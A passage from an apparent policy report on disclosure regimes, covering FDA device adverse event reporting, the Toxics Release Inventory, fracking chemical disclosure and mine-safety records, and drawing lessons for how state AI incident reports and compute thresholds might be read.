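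The form has a field for the number of events, but in 423 reports the manufacturer entered "1", which hid 11,902 events from anyone adding up that field. Of the reports, 57% did not identify any problem with the device or its use, and 55% missed the 30-day deadline. The researchers said the FDA had allowed some companies to file such reports (Kenner, 2026, *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*).

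The FDA launched a new adverse event system for all its products in March 2026 and planned to move MAUDE into it in May. The new system should be easier to search, but Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that it does not change what companies must submit.

### How late the reports arrive

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, The BMJ, 2025) measured delays in ordinary reporting. The study took every initial report that manufacturers sent to MAUDE between September 2019 and December 2022, and compared the date the company said it learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report. It counted a report as late if the gap was more than 30 days.

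| Time to report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid dates | 685,094 | 15.5% |
| All reports | 4,432,548 | 100% |

The share of late reports was therefore at least 13.5%, and as much as 29% if all the reports without valid dates were late. BMJ Group's press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* says that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but that number includes the reports without valid dates, some of which may have been on time. The database also does not show which events had the five-day deadline, so the study would not have counted a report as late if it was due in five days and arrived in 20.

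About 7% of death reports (1,004) were late, compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on low-risk devices.

Three of the 3,028 manufacturers accounted for 54.8% of late reports: Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%). But the average late rate per manufacturer was 23.4%, according to Medical Device Network, higher than the rate for all reports combined. Many companies that filed few reports must therefore have filed a large share of them late.

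Becton Dickinson told MedTech Dive that its late reports came from a review of 2 million old service records after an inspection in March 2020, not from customers' complaints. This makes deliberate concealment less likely, but it is a weak defence under the rule, because information from any source starts the reporting period. An employee who repaired a dangerous fault in 2018 may have known enough to start it then.

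Late reports often arrived in large batches. One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of them, or about 42,000, all of which reached the FDA in the month the company recalled the device. Its other reports had arrived steadily and on time, so nothing in the database would have looked unusual before the recall. Everhart told RAPS that the FDA can't really stop such delays until after they happen.

The researchers want the FDA to use its existing powers, which range from seizing products to criminal prosecution. They also suggest publishing a list of the manufacturers with the most late reports, much as the Bennett Institute does for delayed trial results.

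### What a count of reports cannot show

Even complete and punctual reports would not show how dangerous a device is, because MAUDE does not record how often people use it. If 20 million people used glucose meters twice a day for 20 years, the 2.4 million hidden incidents would come to about one for every 120,000 tests. A stapler that failed once in 1,000 operations would be much less reliable but could easily generate fewer reports. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer* avoided this problem by using yearly sales figures from the manufacturer, which outsiders can't always obtain.

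Many events also go unreported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combined surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had encountered harm or a similar event involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The surveys varied widely, so both figures are rough. Analysts can't reliably use the number of reports to compare devices or years, because the share of events reported depends on each manufacturer's habits and on how closely people are looking.

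Publicity and lawsuits can raise the number of reported injuries even when the device has not changed. In 2013 Marty Makary, a surgeon who later ran the FDA, criticised how few injuries the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot had reported. Within months the FDA let the company file a single report covering about 1,400 injuries alleged in lawsuits, some of which dated back to 2004. That filing would appear as a sudden jump if injuries were counted by filing date, but as only one more injury if each report were counted as one.

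A report does not prove that the device caused the harm. The rule deliberately covers suspicions, and the FDA warns that reports may be incomplete, duplicated or biased. Companies that report more readily can look worse than those that wait for proof.

### Reading a yearly total of AI incidents

California's anonymized annual report on AI incidents will have the same problems, with much smaller numbers. Suppose the state counts two incidents in one year and six in the next (all numbers here are invented). Models may have become more dangerous, but if developers ran ten times as many agents in the second year, incidents per agent fell by 70%. Or if better monitoring raised the share of incidents that companies detect from 20% to 60%, there were ten incidents in each year. One developer searching its old logs after a scandal could also account for the whole increase.

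Frontier developers can supply the missing denominator more easily than device makers, since many of their models run on their own servers. They could tell the state how many hours their agents ran or how many tasks the agents attempted. Developers would probably consider these figures commercially sensitive, but the state could publish only their rate of change.

Officials could fix some of the other problems more easily. They could count events separately from reports, assign each event to the year it happened, and revise earlier totals when late reports arrive. They could also publish how long developers took to notice incidents and how many incidents outsiders noticed first. If developers noticed incidents sooner while the count rose, better monitoring would be a more likely explanation for at least part of the rise.

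A sudden increase would still be a good reason to read the individual reports, which is how Kessler wanted FDA reviewers to use the spreadsheets. California's legislators would have to ask Cal OES for those reports.

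## Toxic releases and fracking chemicals: measured effects of disclosure

Governments compel disclosure partly because they expect companies to behave better when outsiders can see what they do. Economists have tested this expectation on two US environmental regimes, a national inventory of toxic releases and state rules on disclosing the chemicals used in fracking. Releases reported to the inventory fell steeply, but part of that fall may have come from plants that dropped below the reporting threshold. The evidence from fracking is stronger because researchers could measure salt in rivers and streams instead of relying on company reports.

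### What plants report to the inventory

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released 40 tonnes of toxic gas that killed an estimated 2,000 people. Partly in response, Congress passed a law in 1986 that makes US plants report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release each year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory.

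EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), the proceedings of a workshop, describes the reporting rules. Plants with fewer than 10 full-time employees do not have to report. A larger plant must report on a chemical if it manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way, for example as a solvent. It must report how much it released into the air, water and ground, and how much waste it sent elsewhere. The plant may estimate these amounts, and it does not have to say how much of the chemical it used.

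Reported releases fell by 45% between 1988 and 1995, and EPA called the programme "tremendously successful". But the fall is weak evidence that disclosure made plants cleaner. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025) point out in *Internalizing Externalities* that researchers have no emissions data from before the inventory began, so they cannot tell whether releases were already falling. Plants also had other reasons to cut pollution. In a survey from the early 1990s, the reasons they gave most often were compliance with regulations and their employees' health.

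Another problem is that the inventory counts pounds, so a plant looks cleaner if it replaces a large amount of a mild chemical with a small amount of a very toxic one. John Dombrowski, an EPA official at the workshop, said total waste, which includes what plants recycle or treat, was rising while releases fell, and he had no explanation for it.

Investors reacted to the first figures, which EPA released in June 1989. Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the inventory had negative abnormal returns, meaning that their shares did worse than wider market movements would predict. Investors had apparently learned something new about these companies, or expected the publicity to cost the companies money. A fall in share prices gives managers a reason to pollute less, but it does not show that they did. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013)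 reports that later market reactions varied by industry.

### How a threshold can make a plant look cleaner

Suppose two plants clean metal parts with the same solvent, so the 10,000-pound threshold applies. Plant A cuts its solvent use by 5%, from 10,500 to 9,975 pounds, and Plant B cuts its use by 20%, from 20,000 to 16,000 pounds. Each plant's releases fall by the same percentage as its use.

| | Released in year 1, in pounds | Released in year 2 | Reported in year 2 |
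|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 6,000 | 5,700 | No report |
| Plant B | 4,000 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,900 | 3,200 |
| Change from year 1 | | −11% | −68% |

Anyone who adds up the reports will conclude that pollution fell by more than two-thirds. They will also rank Plant A as cleaner than Plant B, although Plant A released more solvent and made a smaller cut.

Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know*, used data from Massachusetts to estimate how much this matters. Plants there must report how much of a chemical they use as well as how much they release. The state's form also asks plants that have stopped reporting a chemical to explain why, but answering is optional.

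In the 2004 version of her study, in the workshop proceedings, Bennear found 3,758 cases between 1990 and 1999 in which a plant reported a chemical one year and not the next. Plants gave a reason in 1,271 of these cases, and in about two-thirds of those they were still using the chemical, but in amounts below the threshold. For the rest, Bennear predicted the reason from the plant's industry, its past releases and how close it had been to the threshold. She then calculated the total fall in releases under three assumptions about plants that had dropped below the threshold.

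| Assumed releases after a plant drops below the threshold | Fall in total releases, 1991–1999 |
|---|---|
| Zero, as most users of the data assume | 53.9% |
| Declining at the average rate of plants that still report | 36.4% |
| Unchanged from the last report | 30.9% |

At most, the threshold accounts for 23 of the 54 percentage points, or roughly 40% of the recorded fall. The share dropped to about 15% when Bennear counted only the plants that had said they were below the threshold. The higher figure assumes that plants' releases stayed the same after they stopped reporting. This is less extreme than it looks, because in the 287 cases where a plant fell below the threshold and later resumed reporting, releases were on average about 800 pounds higher than in its last report before the gap.

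Pollution in Massachusetts fell under all three assumptions, so the data were a fair guide to the direction of change, but they were much less reliable for identifying clean plants. Bennear sorted plants into four equal groups by their releases and found that up to 45% could be in the wrong group. Among plants in the cleanest group, up to 66% belonged in a worse one. An official using the rankings to choose plants for inspection could easily have missed some that should have been inspected.

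Tom Beierle of Resources for the Future, who commented on the study at the workshop, noted that using less of a dangerous chemical is an improvement because it reduces the risk of accidents in transport and at the plant. Massachusetts had been encouraging plants to do this. His point is a good defence of what the plants did, but it does not justify describing lower use as lower pollution.

Bennear also warned against applying her percentages to the whole country, because the average plant in Massachusetts reported far smaller releases than plants elsewhere. Data on lead give a partial view of the national problem. EPA lowered the reporting threshold for lead to 100 pounds in 2001, and the number of plants reporting it rose from 1,997 to 8,444 in one year. Reported releases rose by 69 million pounds, to 443 million. About half the increase came from plants that had not reported lead the year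 before.

The frontier AI laws could create the same false impression. If a developer trained one model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations and its successor with 0.9 × 10^26, the successor would need no transparency report under the US state laws, even if better training methods had made it more capable. Officials could adapt the question on the Massachusetts form to ask any developer that stops reporting why it stopped.

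### The 2006 rule and its reversal

Bennear suggested in 2004 that EPA add this question to the national form, and noted that only removing the thresholds would fully solve the problem. Dombrowski replied that EPA would do neither. EPA was then looking for ways to reduce paperwork, including raising the thresholds.

In December 2006 the agency chose a different method and let plants use a short form for larger amounts of a chemical. The short form names the chemical and identifies the plant but gives no quantities, according to EHS Today's *EPA Eases Requirements for Toxics Reporting*. Plants could already use it if they had less than 500 pounds of the chemical in their releases and other waste combined. For most chemicals the new rule raised this limit to 5,000 pounds, of which the plant could release up to 2,000, according to the environmental consultancy ALL4. The rule also opened the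 short form to some persistent toxic chemicals that build up in living things, for which EPA had until then required the full form.

EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory Burden Reduction Final Rule* (2006) justified the change as a way to reduce the burden on plants and encourage them to recycle or treat waste rather than release it. The second reason has some logic, because a plant with 4,000 pounds of waste could use the short form only if it released no more than half of it.

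A short form also removes less information than a threshold, because readers can still see that the plant handles the chemical and know the most it could have released. But if a plant released 1,900 pounds every year and switched to the short form, anyone who treated the missing figure as zero would record a 1,900-pound drop that never happened.

Congress reversed the rule in March 2009 by barring EPA from spending money to implement it. Senator Frank Lautenberg wrote the provision, according to Crowell & Moring's *Congress Tightens Toxics Release Inventory Reporting for 2008 Chemical Data*. In April 2009, EPA restored the 500-pound limit and again required the full form for persistent toxic chemicals. The relaxation had lasted a little over two years and left a gap in the data for researchers who compare small releases over time.

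### What fracking companies withheld

In hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, a company pumps water, sand and chemicals into deep rock to release oil or gas. Since 2005, federal law has exempted most fracking from the rules on underground injection that protect drinking water, so companies have had no federal duty to disclose the chemicals. States began to require disclosure in 2010. A company must typically report its name, the well's exact location and the concentration of each chemical it used. Most states direct companies to file on FracFocus, a public website that two associations of state regulators created.

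All the states that Bonetti and colleagues studied let companies withhold a chemical's name as a trade secret. Konschnik and Dayalu (2016), in *Hydraulic fracturing chemicals reporting*, analysed 96,449 forms from March 2011 to April 2015. According to ThinkProgress, they found that the withholding rate rose to 16.5% from 2013 onwards, from 11% in the previous two years. More states introduced disclosure rules over the same period.

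SEJ's *Hydraulic Fracturing* cites a much higher figure, from a review for the news service EnergyWire in which 65% of disclosures left out at least one chemical. The two results are compatible if the lower one measures the share of ingredients withheld. A form that withholds two of 20 ingredients has a withholding rate of 10%, but it still counts as incomplete. The share of incomplete forms may be more relevant to someone who wants to test a well for contamination, because the missing chemical could be the one in the water.

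The companies have reason to worry about competitors. Bonetti and colleagues cite research by Fetter and others suggesting that the disclosure rules led companies to imitate the chemical mixes of more productive wells. This benefits the imitators but reduces the reward for developing a better mix.

Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi describe a reporting format, widely encouraged in 2016, that lists chemicals separately from the functions they serve. The public learns which chemicals went into the ground, while competitors have more trouble working out the formula. A company that uses this format has a weaker case for also withholding the chemicals' names.

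Trade-secret claims were hard to challenge, at least in the early years. FracFocus's organisers said they were not subject to public-records laws, according to *Legal Fractures in Chemical Disclosure Laws* (2013). Unless the company had also filed with the state, a property owner had no agency to petition for the name of a withheld chemical. States that sent the reports to this private website therefore made withheld names harder to obtain, although most of the other information became easier to find.

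### Water quality before and after the state rules

Bonetti and colleagues asked whether fracking polluted less once states required disclosure. They combined records of 154,324 wells in 16 states with 325,351 measurements of surface water from 2006 to 2019. Fracking brings up very salty water from deep underground, so they looked for bromide, chloride, barium and strontium, which are plentiful in that water and do not break down. Higher levels in a stream can indicate a spill or a leak.

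The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how salt levels in watersheds with fracking changed after a state's rule began, then subtracted the change over the same period in nearby watersheds without fracking. (A watershed is an area whose surface water drains to one point.) If salt fell by 15% in the first group and 3% in the second, the estimated effect of the rule would be a fall of about 12%. The subtraction removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a wet year. States introduced their rules at different times, so a single national event is unlikely to explain the results.

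| What the researchers compared | Change after disclosure rules |
|---|---|
| Fracking watersheds with others in the same state | −14% |
| Fracking watersheds with closer neighbours in the same river sub-basin | −9% |
| The same, using only neighbours on higher ground | About −17% |
| The rise in salt 91 to 180 days after drilling of a new well starts | 22% smaller |
| Watersheds with only conventional drilling, which the rules did not cover | No significant change |

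The third estimate is larger because it accounts for pollution flowing downstream. A comparison watershed downstream of a fracking site also becomes cleaner when the site does, which makes the measured effect smaller than the true one.

Other results support the view that companies became more careful. Spills and leaks became less likely, especially those involving wastewater. Companies drilled slightly fewer new wells, but production from those they drilled did not change. Oxygen, faecal bacteria and phosphorus, three measures of water quality that have little to do with fracking, showed no consistent pattern.

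The study's estimated fall in bromide was not statistically significant, and measurements of everything except chloride were sparse in some places. States chose when to adopt their rules, and although the study found that public pressure, politics and the amount of drilling did not predict the timing, this is weaker evidence than a random order would give. The upper estimate also changed between drafts. *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2023) gave a range of 9% to 17%. Earlier research had linked fracking to salt levels well below toxic limits, so the improvement may have mattered more to fish than to people.

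The salt comes mainly from wastewater, but the forms cover only the chemicals that companies pump into the well. Surprisingly, then, companies handled their wastewater better even though nobody had made them disclose what was in it. This suggests that they were responding to public attention rather than to the content of the forms. It may also explain why the rules had an effect despite so many trade-secret claims, since neighbours could still see who was drilling, where and when. These findings do not show whether full disclosure of the chemicals would have achieved more.

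### Mine-safety records that were already public

The fracking rules supplied new information and publicity together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The effect of publicity is easier to isolate in US mining. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. These records were already public, so the law changed only where they appeared.

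*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports with mines whose owners did not, and found that the first group became safer. *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* (Woody) gives figures from a working version of the study, which covered 151 SEC-registered owners. Citations for safety violations fell by about 11% per hour of inspection, and injuries fell by 13%. Inspectors issue the citations, so mines could not have produced that fall simply by reporting fewer accidents.

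Labour productivity fell at the mines that improved, presumably because miners who spend more time on precautions dig less. Christensen and colleagues called the evidence for this fall only "suggestive" in an early abstract, but they state it as a finding in the published version. Whether the trade-off was worthwhile depends on how much output the mines lost for each injury they prevented.

Investors seem to have paid more attention once the records appeared in documents they already read. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems*, an earlier version of the study, found that a company's value fell by 0.39% on average when it disclosed an imminent danger order, which inspectors issue when miners are at immediate risk.

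The comparison assumes that safety at both groups of mines would otherwise have followed the same trend. Companies registered with the SEC tend to be larger and more visible than other mine owners, so they may have had other reasons to improve. The result is also little evidence about owners without outside shareholders, who have no share price to protect.

### Who put the information to use

Disclosure had its largest measured effects where people nearby were ready to use it. In the fracking study, salt levels fell further in counties with a local newspaper or an environmental group, and in areas where publicly traded companies owned more of the wells. Local news coverage, protests and the number of volunteers at anti-fracking groups all increased soon after the rules took effect. Water quality improved again when FracFocus made its data easier to use. Places with active newspapers and campaigners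 differ from other places in many ways, so this evidence is weaker than the main comparison, but the findings are consistent with one another.

Research on the toxics inventory shows a similar pattern. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, studied 25,523 plants and found that those with more newspapers nearby received more coverage of their emissions. In the EPA workshop proceedings, Kraft, Abel and Stephan report that states with more members of conservation groups had a higher ratio of plants cutting their releases to plants increasing them. The same factors explained very little about total waste, which suggests that pressure mainly affected releases, the figure the public was watching.

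Companies may act in anticipation of public pressure. Elizabeth David, a consultant at the workshop, interviewed about 100 firms in Wisconsin in the 1990s. Their main reason for reducing pollution was to stay within the law, but the second was their ranking in the inventory, even though she saw few communities act on it. One steel firm in Green Bay that ranked badly switched from etching metal with acid to grinding it. This dismayed the local sewage agency, which had been using the firm's waste acid to remove phosphorus from the water.

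The US state laws keep incident reports confidential, so neighbours, journalists and investors cannot pressure a frontier developer over a particular incident, as they could over a particular well or mine, unless they learn of it another way. Based on the mining study, lawmakers could require developers with public shareholders to list already public AI incidents in their financial reports, which would reach investors who never read system cards.
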